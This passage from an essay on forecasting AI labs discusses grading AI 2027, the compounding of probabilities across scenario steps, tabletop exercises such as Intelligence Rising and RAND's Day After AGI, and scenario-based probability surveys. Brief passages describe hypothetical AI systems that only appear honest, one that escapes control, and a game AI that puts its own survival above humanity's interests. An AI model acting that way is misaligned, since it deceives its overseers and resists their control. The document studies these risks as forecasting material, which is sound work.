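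Two other claims about conduct were treated the same way. In the story, OpenBrain assures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests, and its alignment team wonders whether the model is honest or has only learned to appear so. The grading of the first claim covers models' ability to hack and to help with biological weapons, but not what any company told officials. The grading of the second covers whether there were new incidents of extreme behaviour by chatbots, citing one possible example, but not what safety staff believed. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* made a related complaint, that claims about alignment can't be graded like benchmark scores and revenue.

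Most of the claims in the table had not come due by February 2026, including those about staff, the theft, clearances, the safety team's defeat and the Oversight Committee. The 65 per cent is therefore very weak evidence of whether *AI 2027* is a good guide to how labs behave. The group's list of measures to watch in 2026 won't change this much, because none of them concerns the standing of a safety team. The scenario's figures for the end of the year are: $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation for the leading company, AI making software research 1.9 times as fast, and models completing coding tasks of about three working weeks with 80 per cent reliability.

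Forecasters could write questions for some of the missing claims now. One could be "Will the US Department of Defense require security clearances for all staff working on a lab's frontier models by the end of 2027?" The answer would be observable, at least if the contract became public. "Will a lab's safety team lose an argument about whether to pause a model?" would be harder to resolve, probably requiring someone to leak the memo, as happens in the story.

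### Ten steps at 80 per cent

A common objection is that such a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong. The science blog The NESS (2026) describes the scenario's basic elements as individually plausible but the whole scenario as unlikely. Both judgements can be right, because each added step makes a story less probable. If ten steps each have an 80 per cent chance, given the steps before, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 per cent, and *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps.

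If a reader instead gives each of the ten events an 80 per cent chance without assuming that the earlier ones happen, the chance of all ten could be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent. It would be close to 80 if the events had a common cause. For example, if AI greatly speeds up research at the leading lab, closer government involvement, tighter security and a desperate rival all become more likely.

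A scenario's probability also depends on how specifically its steps are worded. "China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027" is much less likely than "a Chinese lab has a nearly equal model by the end of 2027", and the later story may depend only on the second. If broader wording raised the chance of each of the ten steps from 80 to 95 per cent, their combined chance would be 60 per cent. The team allows for this in its prediction that models will come to reason in a form humans can't read, naming other developments, such as artificial languages, that would have much the same effect on the story.

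The objection is decisive against reading *AI 2027* as a timetable, but the scenario can still be useful as a set of forecasts. Someone who gives each of ten steps an 80 per cent chance expects about two to fail, so eight successes would be a good result. As with other conditional questions, the grader sets aside steps whose conditions never occurred, such as the government's response to a theft that didn't happen.

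Leaving out failures may also make the story too fast. A lawsuit, a chip shortage or a failed training run is unlikely in any given month, so a writer who always chooses the most likely event will include none of them, even though some will probably happen over several years. Most such surprises cause delays, which may be one reason the scenario was faster than its writers' median forecasts.

### What writing out a plan can expose

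The AI Futures Project values detailed scenarios for testing policy proposals as well as for forecasting accurately. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes things better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story has acted in their own interest. If the writer can't produce a plausible story, that is a strong reason to doubt the proposal, though producing one doesn't prove that the proposal is good.

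The group's best example comes from writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a system that can replace the best programmers. While writing it, the group realised that a robust agreement would need technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist yet. Someone making a general argument for a treaty could easily have overlooked this. The group added a crash programme to the story to develop the technology, and the discovery also changed which policies it considered urgent.

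A forecaster can apply the same test to a lab's promises. Anthropic, for example, has promised to delay a highly capable model when no competitor is close. At OpenBrain's meeting in September 2027, the safety team has worrying but circumstantial evidence and the Chinese rival is two months behind, so that promise wouldn't apply. It wouldn't help the safety team or stop the leaders from continuing. The story doesn't show how likely this situation is.

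This is a good answer to the objection about probability when the reader wants to test a plan. A story with a 1 per cent chance of coming true may show the software firm that its contract has no exit clause. The missing clause would hurt the firm in any future in which the supplier withdraws the model, and the chance of a withdrawal might be 15 per cent. But the answer doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the withdrawal will happen, and *AI 2027* was a forecast with the stated aim of predictive accuracy.

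The group acknowledges that readers can't tell which parts of a scenario the writers are sure of, and that it would be awkward to interrupt the story with "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". A footnote could give the figure, and would make later grading much easier. The group also acknowledges that writers may become too confident in a future because they have imagined it vividly. One reader worried that governments often act on ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may leave out the most important decisions.

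The AI Futures Project has since written scenarios that start from other assumptions. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, from January 2026, involves several rival labs, which fits the close race better than OpenBrain's long lead does. In the scenario, after an AI system contributes to deaths in intensive care, the White House places more federal staff in each of the leading companies in mid-2027, and Congress requires the companies to hand over their models for national security tests. The group also publishes forecasts without a story. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds companies' revenue and the speed-up from AI to the evidence used to estimate when coding will be fully automated.

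The largest new scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group recommends this treaty but doesn't predict it, so nobody can grade it as a forecast. A reader who admired the scenario noticed that it has no branch in which the American government takes over the AI companies, although politicians would have strong reasons to do so and could use existing legal powers. The writers had worked through the treaty in great detail, but that did not lead them to consider a takeover.

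## Role-play and tabletop exercises with AI labs as players

Whoever writes a detailed scenario decides what every lab and government in it will do. In a tabletop exercise, different people play those actors and respond to one another, so even the organiser doesn't know how it will end.

Forecasters use role-play and tabletop exercises when each actor's choice depends on what the others do. Suppose a panel gives each of two rival labs a 50 per cent chance of delaying its next model. If the labs decided independently, the chance that both delay would be 25 per cent. But if each lab has an 80 per cent chance of delaying when the other does, and a 20 per cent chance when it doesn't, the chance that both delay is 40 per cent. The chance that only one delays falls from 50 per cent to 20, though each lab's overall chance is still 50 per cent.

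A panel can deal with one such dependence by answering a conditional question. But four actors who each make one yes-or-no decision in each of four turns can produce 65,536 sequences of decisions, and no panel could estimate the probability of every one. A game follows only one sequence, but its players make each decision in response to what has just happened.

### How to run an exercise

A tabletop exercise could address the earlier question of whether a lab that has declared a model risky will hold it back for at least 30 days. The organiser first chooses the roles, including only actors who could change the answer, such as the lab, its closest rival, the government and a large customer. Two or three people can play each role. If the organiser wants to learn about the lab's internal conditions, the chief executive, the head of safety and the head of sales need separate roles, because a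 single player for the whole lab can't show one of them overruling another.

Each player receives a card with private goals. The head of sales might need to close a contract this quarter, and the head of safety might want a written record of having objected. Without such goals, people tend to do what they personally think is right. The cards also hold private information, such as that the rival's model is behind schedule. Everyone also gets a public briefing that covers what an attentive newspaper reader would know.

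Each turn might represent a month or a year. The teams negotiate, then write down their actions before seeing anyone else's. The facilitator decides the outcomes of all the actions together, a step called adjudication, so that no team gains by moving last. The facilitator can use fixed rules, dice or personal judgement, often in combination. For example, if a rival tries to hire the lab's head of safety, the facilitator might put the chance of success at 40 per cent and roll dice to decide. Large military wargames have a separate group of adjudicators, the "white cell", partly so that players don't suspect the facilitator of steering the game.

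A forecaster will probably learn more from the debrief after the exercise than from how the exercise ends. Before anyone reveals the private cards, players should say what they believed and wanted during play, because they will remember their reasoning differently once they know the truth. It also helps to ask each player which single fact would have changed their decision.

### Intelligence Rising

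The best-documented exercise with AI companies as players is Intelligence Rising, which grew out of role-plays at Oxford and Cambridge in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

The four teams are the governments of the United States and China, a US technology company such as Microsoft or Alphabet, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research capacity among projects. It may keep either choice secret. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, and uses these to decide whether an action succeeds. A separate score for global stability starts at 7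 out of 10 and has typically dropped to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

A "technology tree" shows which advances depend on which others. It has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, research leads to what the designers call radically transformative AI, with effects on society comparable to those of farming or the steam engine. New products create "concerns", such as disinformation, which teams can use actions to reduce.

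The tree includes safety technologies, but research capacity used on them isn't available for making the AI more capable. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe, with odds set by whoever runs the game. Teams that choose to deploy in the same turn roll separately, and the game ends badly if any of their systems is unsafe. For example, if each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the game ends well 70 per cent of the time with one deployment, 49 per cent with two and 34 per cent with three.

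### What happened in the games

When companies in the games did their research openly, they almost always ended up racing. They recruited each other's staff and put most of their capacity into capabilities. They spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it until the last turns, when they hurried to fill the gaps or tried to get governments to pay. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events across all the games. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying.

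Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity would not. The games that went well generally had early trust-building between governments or a pause before the final level of technology.

Relations between companies and states differed by country. Although the facilitator had introduced the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, they often behaved as one actor, and their players spent most turns at the same table. American companies usually sided with Washington too, but they wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation, and they deceived their government more often. Late in the game, the United States tended to form a partnership with a company, and the company often kept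 the final decision on deployment. Such a partnership would not have counted as government-led at the workshop on government projects described earlier.

For forecasting labs, the most striking result Gruetzemacher and colleagues report is that no deploying team ever chose to wait because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that option in almost every game. Many players knew the arguments about AI risk well, and some worked in the field.

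Suppose the facilitators made this offer in 40 games and no team waited. Laplace's rule would then give the next team about a 2 per cent chance of waiting, but it would be a mistake to apply that figure to a real lab. Teams have victory conditions, and they often reach the final technology on the last turn, when there is no later turn in which to benefit from waiting. A real company would still exist after waiting a month, and Anthropic did hold back Mythos. Some teams also agreed to pause development before the final level, though the facilitators call such caution perhaps less realistic.

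### How the designers' assumptions enter

In 2019 and 2020 the designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts. They wanted players to feel that change could come sooner than they expected, and a short timeline also kept the world's politics recognisable. They now think this pace was closer to what happened than their real forecasts were. They may be right, but the pace affects everything else in the game. A government has eight policy actions in which to prepare if radically transformative AI arrives after four turns, and 16 if it arrives after eight.

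Several of the reported patterns owe something to the rules or to the facilitators' rulings.

| Pattern | What favours it in the game |
|---|---|
| Governments react late and stability falls | The designers intended companies to race ahead unless governments act early |
| China nationalises companies more easily than the United States | Facilitators make the American team pass extra checks, which stand for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge |
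| Several teams reach the final technology together | The facilitator may announce one team's secret breakthrough as someone else's independent discovery |
| American policy changes abruptly | A dice roll decides an election every second turn |

These assumptions may all be good, and American courts and legislators probably would resist a nationalisation. But a forecaster can't count the games as further evidence for that, because the rules assumed it. Patterns that the rules didn't dictate are more informative, such as the Chinese players' decision to sit together, or the companies' habit of talking about safety while postponing it.

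Even these depend on who was playing. Most of the groups came from Europe and North America, and the five largest games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The facilitators noticed that Western players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and that even Americans found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. This shows what such players think a sensible Chinese government would do, but it is weak evidence of how the actual government would behave.

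The record of the games is thin as well. All the observations came from three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the article. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and written a client report for about a quarter. For the rest they relied on memory, which favours dramatic endings. A fourth author, who ran no games, had each facilitator list their insights separately before they compared notes. This was a sensible precaution, but the facilitators had been exchanging experiences for years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about these limits, but nobody can check their counts when they write that something happened in "most" games or "a few".

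The game's companies are also very simple. Start-ups appear only as outside shocks, so OpenAI enters through Microsoft's investment in it and Anthropic is not a player. No team has a board, a safety department or a chief executive who could be fired, so the game deals mostly with a lab's external conditions and its choices as a single actor.

### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, participants play government officials, and the AI lab is part of the problem they must address. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a crisis. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office without imitating the person who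 holds it. A subject-matter expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the facilitator, who plays the National Security Advisor, asks what the president should do. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players receive another briefing and advise again. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario.

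The lab has its largest part in the scenario from *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six times. Players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI, and asked for direct government support.

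The players' advice depended on what they took AGI to be and how much time they thought they had to adjust to it. Some thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first, and favoured a more aggressive response even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures and making relations with China less stable. Others worried more about the safety of the technology and were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Everyone had the same briefing, but a player who thinks of AGI as a system that matches people at intellectual work may expect to have years to adjust, while one who expects it to improve itself quickly to superhuman levels may expect to have only weeks.

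An organiser could make the discussion easier to follow by fixing the definition and the lead time in the briefing, but the advice would then hold only for that definition and lead time. It would be better to give half the groups one definition and half the other, and compare their recommendations. Some disagreement would probably remain, since Sarma and colleagues find that forecasters with the same definitions and information still differ substantially about AI.

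In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. If China had done it, players wanted to prepare for conflict in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted China's immediate help in shutting down networks. They recognised that the government couldn't do both, so they asked for the ability to identify an attacker quickly. Many added that the government might need the labs for this, because most people with the necessary skills work there.

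These exercises give forecasters evidence about how officials might respond to a lab. They provide little evidence about the lab itself, because RAND's writers decided in advance that the company would ask for help. The players were well placed to judge the official response, although only 17 of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

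Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, describes the aim of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". Soon after the first report appeared, he counted 52 runs of nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten more exercises about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident, with 119 participants.

RAND has also begun to look at companies' own choices. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research. It suggests, among other things, that frontier developers have a separate risk department and a formal route for escalating warnings. A designer of a game about a lab could test the escalation route by giving the head of safety a direct line to the board in half the runs.

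### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, runs a game that begins partway through that scenario, in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI system that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The group chose this point because it considers the rest of the scenario much less predictable, and because it expects governments to start considering extreme measures around then. Each game takes four hours and needs eight to 14 people. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

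In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes a game in which he played the AI. Other players took roles including the American president, the president's chief of staff, and a single role representing everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace set out in *AI 2027*. Dice determined the AI's values, and in this game it was not malicious but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than he could.

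The AI Futures Project reports that most of its more than 30 games ended with superintelligence, all included cyberattacks, and a few escalated to a world war. It gives no tally, and it has published much less about its games than the Intelligence Rising team has. The frequency of superintelligence is unsurprising because the rules make the AI improve at the pace described in *AI 2027* unless somebody stops it. Dice also help determine whether the AI is dangerous, so the share of games with a dangerous AI isn't evidence of how likely one is in reality.

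Both this game and Intelligence Rising feature constant hacking and a race between two blocs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if sceptics had built one of the games, because both groups of designers worry about the same risks. Both designs also encourage hacking, since one game starts after a theft and the other gives every team a cyber score to use.

Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame* describes an animal-welfare version of the format. The game had four rounds in three hours, and organisers assigned roles such as frontier lab, government and food company based on what each participant knew.

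### Can role-play predict real decisions?

None of these exercises has a forecasting record. The best evidence that role-play can predict outcomes comes from experiments outside AI by the forecasting researcher Kesten Green. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Green used six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a telecommunications takeover and an occupation of a museum by artists. Groups of role-players read a short description of a conflict and their own parts, then acted it out until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Each group's decision counted as one forecast. Other people read about the same conflicts and predicted what the parties would decide.

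| Method | People | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 290 | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 933 | 158 | 64% |

The percentages are averages over the six conflicts. Role-play was right more than twice as often as unaided judgement, but each role-play forecast required about six people.

*Role thinking* (2011), a later study by Green and J. Scott Armstrong, helps to explain the difference. They asked people to put themselves in each party's position and think through what it would do, without acting anything out. Over nine conflicts, students who did this were right 33 per cent of the time and naval postgraduates 31 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing and 60 per cent for groups who played the same conflicts out. Apparently people can't easily imagine how several parties will react to one another. This also counts against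 the single detailed scenario, because its writers have to imagine every side's moves, and it may be the best justification for the *AI 2027* team's games.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The 158 role-play forecasts concern only six conflicts, so one or two unusual cases could change the average substantially. The experiment tested game theorists working from brief descriptions, and a theorist with weeks to build a proper model might have done better. A researcher who knows how a dispute ended may also unintentionally write role descriptions that point players towards that ending. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Green and Armstrong, who recommend the method.

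Even if the 64 per cent figure is right for such disputes, it may not apply to AI labs. The nurses and their employers argued about pay, which the role-players understood. In a game about a lab, the facilitator has to tell the players what the technology can do, and may be wrong. Players also don't know how the real lab makes decisions, unless they have worked there recently. Green's role-players settled one dispute, whereas players in an AI exercise make a series of decisions, so the final outcome is less likely to be right than any single step, as in a detailed scenario.

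Green was also able to compare his results with what had happened, which exercises about AI have so far not done. An organiser could run ten short games about a decision that a lab must make within six months, publish how many ended each way, and later compare those results with the lab's decision.

### One turn about a delayed release

The following turn is invented. It uses the roles suggested earlier, with three people playing the lab.

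> It is March 2028. The lab's new model can find serious flaws in banking software, and the lab has declared that the model crosses a risk threshold. Better safeguards will take 60 days. The head of sales knows that a $400 million contract lapses in 30 days. The rival lab knows from its private card that its model is at least 90 days from release, but it has told reporters to expect something soon. The government has asked for a copy of the model and has three people who can test it. The head of safety wants to wait. After ten minutes, the chief executive writes down the lab's action: release a "preview" to the 20 largest customers now, and make everyone else wait 60 days.

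The exercise showed the organiser that the panel's question, whether the lab would hold its model back for at least 30 days, is ambiguous. The players gave a preview to selected customers, so the answer is arguably both yes and no. A real lab could do the same, so the resolution criteria should state whether such a preview counts as a release.

In the debrief, the chief executive explains that the rival seemed about two weeks away, and that the lab would have waited if it had known about the 90 days. This suggests that a lab's estimate of its lead matters more than the contract, but one person's explanation is weak evidence. The organiser could run the turn ten times with new players and reveal the rival's true date in five of the runs. Suppose the lab waits in four of those five and in one of the others. Even if revealing the date made no difference, a gap that large in either direction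 would arise about one time in five, so the organiser would need more runs.

The share of runs in which the lab waits is not the probability that a real lab would wait, however many runs there are. The organiser made up the 60 days, the $400 million and the rival's bluff, and players might have waited every time if the contract had been worth $4 million. They also had no shareholders or colleagues to answer to. The organiser can take a better question back to the panel, such as whether the lab will hold back a risky model if its closest rival has publicly announced a release date at least 90 days away. Former employees on the panel may know whether the lab has ever been in that position.

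## Joining scenarios to probabilities and warning signs

A panel can ask conditional questions, such as whether a lab will hold back a risky model if its rival is at least 90 days from release. The condition can also be a whole scenario, such as when a panel asks how likely a licensing law is if AI progress is fast. To get an overall forecast for the law, the panel also has to estimate how likely fast progress is, but many scenario planners refuse to assign probabilities to their scenarios.

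### Should a scenario have a probability?

Planners worry that readers will misuse probabilities attached to scenarios. A manager who sees three scenarios marked 60, 30 and 10 per cent may plan for the first and ignore the others. Sarma and colleagues warn against building plans around comfortable futures that seem probable, and note that preparing for harder ones often produces tools that also help in easier ones. Planners also doubt that anyone has the evidence for such probabilities. There are too few past cases to tell whether a state takeover of a lab has a 5 or a 15 per cent chance, so a panel's estimate of "9 per cent" would look more precise than the evidence allows. An accurate probability for a detailed story would also be tiny, and readers who saw it might ignore the danger the story illustrates.

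Many forecasters reply that a scenario without a probability can't be wrong, so its writers never learn whether their judgement is good. Readers will also supply their own probability, often without noticing. And the writers have already judged some futures more worthy of attention than others by choosing a handful from thousands of combinations.

The best argument for attaching probabilities to scenarios is that they help a firm decide which precautions are worth paying for. Sarma and colleagues describe the common argument for preparing early, that being unprepared for advanced AI would cost more than preparing too much. They point out that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precaution. In the earlier example, the software firm that depends on one lab's model should prepare for a loss with a chance above 10 per cent. If the firm faces three such losses,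 with chances of 30, 12 and 3 per cent, it should prepare for the first two. Without probabilities, it would have no reason to leave out the third, or a fourth and a fifth. Rough estimates are enough, as long as the whole range of each lies on one side of the 10 per cent threshold.

Planners can justify some actions without probabilities. Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are worthwhile whenever transformative AI arrives from those that make sense only on a particular timeline. The firm can keep its data in a format that any supplier's model can read, which is cheap and helps in every scenario. Building its own model would be a waste in most of them. So planners can reasonably refuse to give probabilities when the scenarios are detailed stories, or when the plan is cheap and helps in every scenario. They should give at least rough ones when a plan is expensive and helps in only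 one broad class of scenarios.

### From three scenarios to one forecast

To join the two methods, the organiser first turns the scenarios into classes that don't overlap and together cover every outcome. For AI progress, a written rule could define "fast" as some agreed measure doubling at least every five months, "slow" as the measure taking longer than a year to double, and "steady" as everything in between. The panel then estimates the chance of each class, and the chance that the lab condition holds if that class occurs.

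The condition in the invented example below is binding licensing, meaning that by the end of 2029 a law in the lab's home country forbids releasing a frontier model without a licence.

| AI progress | Chance of scenario | Chance of licensing in that scenario | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Steady | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Slow | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Any | 100% | | 35% |

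Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, and their sum is the overall chance of licensing. In symbols,

P(L) = Σ P(Sᵢ) × P(L | Sᵢ),

where L is licensing and the Sᵢ are the scenarios.

The organiser should also ask for the overall chance directly, preferably before the panelists see the scenarios, so that they don't work it out from their other answers. A panelist who says 20 per cent and also gives the numbers in the table has contradicted themselves. The organiser can't tell which answer is wrong, but can show the panelist what 20 per cent would require. The panelist could keep the scenario probabilities and lower the chances of licensing to 40, 14 and 5 per cent, or keep the chances of licensing and change the scenario probabilities to something like 5 per cent for fast progress, 35 for steady and 60 for slow. Most people will find one of these changes easier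 to accept than the other, or will decide that their direct answer was a hasty guess.

Splitting the forecast also shows why people agree or disagree. Suppose one panelist accepts the chances of licensing in the table but gives fast, steady and slow progress probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, for an overall forecast of 46 per cent. Another accepts the original scenario probabilities but thinks governments will be stricter, and puts the chances of licensing at 85, 35 and 15 per cent. This forecast is also 46 per cent overall. News that AI progress has slowed should change the second panelist's forecast more, because that forecast depends more on which scenario occurs. News about votes in the legislature bears more directly on what the two panelists disagree about.

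The organiser should multiply each panelist's probabilities together before averaging across the panel. Suppose Ann puts the chance of fast progress at 50 per cent, and the chance of licensing if progress is fast at 80 per cent. Her chance of both is 40 per cent. If Ben's figures are 10 and 20 per cent, his chance of both is 2 per cent. The average of 40 and 2 per cent is 21 per cent, but multiplying the average chance of fast progress (30 per cent) by the average chance of licensing (50 per cent) gives only 15 per cent.

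A conditional probability also doesn't show that one event causes another. The panel may expect licensing when progress is fast because fast progress makes accidents more likely, and accidents lead to laws. In that case, a lab that slowed its own research to avoid licensing might still face it, because a competitor's accident would have the same effect.

### What economists expect if progress is rapid

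*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent exercise of this kind and covers the American economy. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. It described three scenarios, in which AI capabilities progress slowly, moderately or rapidly by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and research that would otherwise take years takes months or even days.

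Participants gave the probability that a future panel of experts would most often choose each scenario as the best match for the world in 2030. The economists' average probabilities were 38.6 per cent for slow progress, 47.4 for moderate and 14.0 for rapid. Participants then forecast growth and other outcomes, overall and in each scenario. The table gives the median forecast of annual growth for the five years to 2050.

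| Group | Overall | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force, now about 62 per cent, to fall to 55 per cent by 2050 if progress is rapid. These would be large changes, but Karger and colleagues point out that each has a historical parallel, such as the growth after the Second World War.

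The overall forecasts show little of the difference that the economists expected very capable AI to make. For the years to 2030, they expected growth of 2.5 per cent overall and 3.3 per cent with rapid progress. If those were one person's average expectations, growth in the other two scenarios would be about 2.4 per cent, and the 14 per cent chance of rapid progress would add about 0.1 percentage points to the overall figure.

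Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came more from different forecasts for the same scenario than from different scenario probabilities. Knowing how fast AI will improve would therefore not resolve most of the disagreement about its economic effects. The same may be true of labs, since two people who agree on the pace of progress can still disagree about whether a government will license models or a board will fire its chief executive. Nobody seems to have tested this with a panel on a particular lab.

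The survey's exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with a sample of 121, and the economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for experience and region lowered the economists' growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress from 4.0 to 3.5 per cent but left their overall forecast at 2.5, so the apparent effect of rapid progress shrank by a third.

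The survey also shows how often people contradict themselves. The researchers asked the experts, but not the public, to review inconsistent answers. They then dropped any overall forecast that lay outside the range of the same person's three scenario forecasts. For growth, this left 64 of the 69 economists and 261 of the 401 members of the public. The rule is lenient. The panelist who gave licensing a 20 per cent chance would pass it, because 20 lies between 10 and 60, even though their other answers imply 35.

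### When a share of votes becomes a probability

A scenario forecast can also go wrong before any calculation, when a predicted share of votes is treated as a probability. In its first survey, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of its panelists would, at that point, choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert answered 23 per cent for rapid progress and 28 per cent for slow. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these figures as the average expert's probabilities for the scenarios themselves.

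In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who expects 30 per cent of the others to choose "slow" will answer 30 whether they are 51 or 99 per cent sure of it. Similarly, a candidate expected to win 55 per cent of the vote may have a 90 per cent chance of winning the election.

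titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that three different questions had become mixed up. The table adapts titotal's example of an expert who gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance and thinks the future panel may misjudge what has happened.

| Question | What the expert assumes about the panel | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | Nothing | 23% |
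| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid" most often? | 90% likely if progress was rapid, 20% if not | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 85% if progress was rapid, 20% if not | 35% |

LEAP asked the third question, but its report described the second in a footnote and presented the answers in the main text as if LEAP had asked the first. The expert's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. It is 35 per cent if the organiser scores forecasts by their squared error, as LEAP does. Under absolute error, it is 20 per cent, the share the expert expects in the more likely case.

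Probably few panelists worked this out. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not restate the task at the end. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both its report and its announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but nobody knows how many panelists misread the question when they answered it.

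The institute had good reason to ask about votes, because the organisers can count the panelists' votes in 2030, score the forecasts and reward accuracy even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. The institute also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, because each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted both points and suggested asking for a direct probability as well as a forecast of the panel's vote. This would add only a minute or two to the survey and would show readers what the experts themselves believe.

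Bouchard also criticised the scenarios for having no option in which AI stalls. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected a stall would still have to choose "slow", and might raise their other estimates because the lowest option describes so much progress. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that some participants thought the slow scenario had already come true. Neither side can show how much the wording mattered without a second version of the question. The missing option would matter for a lab, though, because a company whose models stop improving may lose its investors, while one in the slow scenario could still have plenty to sell.

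The surveyed economists gave the probability that each scenario would be a panel's most common choice, which is the second question in the table. Their answers are real probabilities, but their 14 per cent for rapid progress still isn't comparable with LEAP's 23. Before answering, they also saw LEAP's preliminary averages and an accurate description of what those averages measured, and they may have stayed close to them.

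### Imagining a future makes it seem likelier

Working through scenarios can also lead people to give probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the economists' survey, found this in experiments he described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked people to judge the probabilities of different futures for countries such as Canada, which might break up. They then worked through scenarios showing how particular outcomes could come about, and judged the probabilities again. As they imagined more futures in detail, they raised the probabilities of many of them without lowering the rest enough. The effect was stronger among open-minded forecasters who drew on many ideas than among those committed to one big theory, presumably because the open-minded forecasters found more of the scenarios believable.

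Writing scenarios could make a panel's forecast about a lab inconsistent, as in this invented example. The panel first gives the lab a 70 per cent chance of staying independent and a 30 per cent chance of losing its independence. The panelists then write stories about four ways the lab could lose it, and give a merger 20 per cent, a state takeover 15 per cent, a bankruptcy 10 per cent and a forced break-up 10 per cent. These add up to 55 per cent instead of 30, and the panelists still give independence 70 per cent, so the total is 125 per cent.

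Dividing every number by 1.25 brings the total back to 100 but doesn't remove the bias. The chance of independence falls from 70 to 56 per cent, and the chance of losing it rises from 30 to 44. These figures changed without any change at the lab, because the panel described four ways it could lose its independence and none in which it would keep it.

To prevent this, the panel can first agree on 30 per cent for any loss of independence, then divide those 30 points among the four stories. But sometimes the stories remind people of a danger they had overlooked, which means the original 30 per cent was too low. The organiser can therefore let panelists change the total if they name the new fact or argument that justifies it. The organiser could also have half the panel write stories in which the lab stays independent, and see whether that group's estimates move the other way.

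### Attaching warning signs

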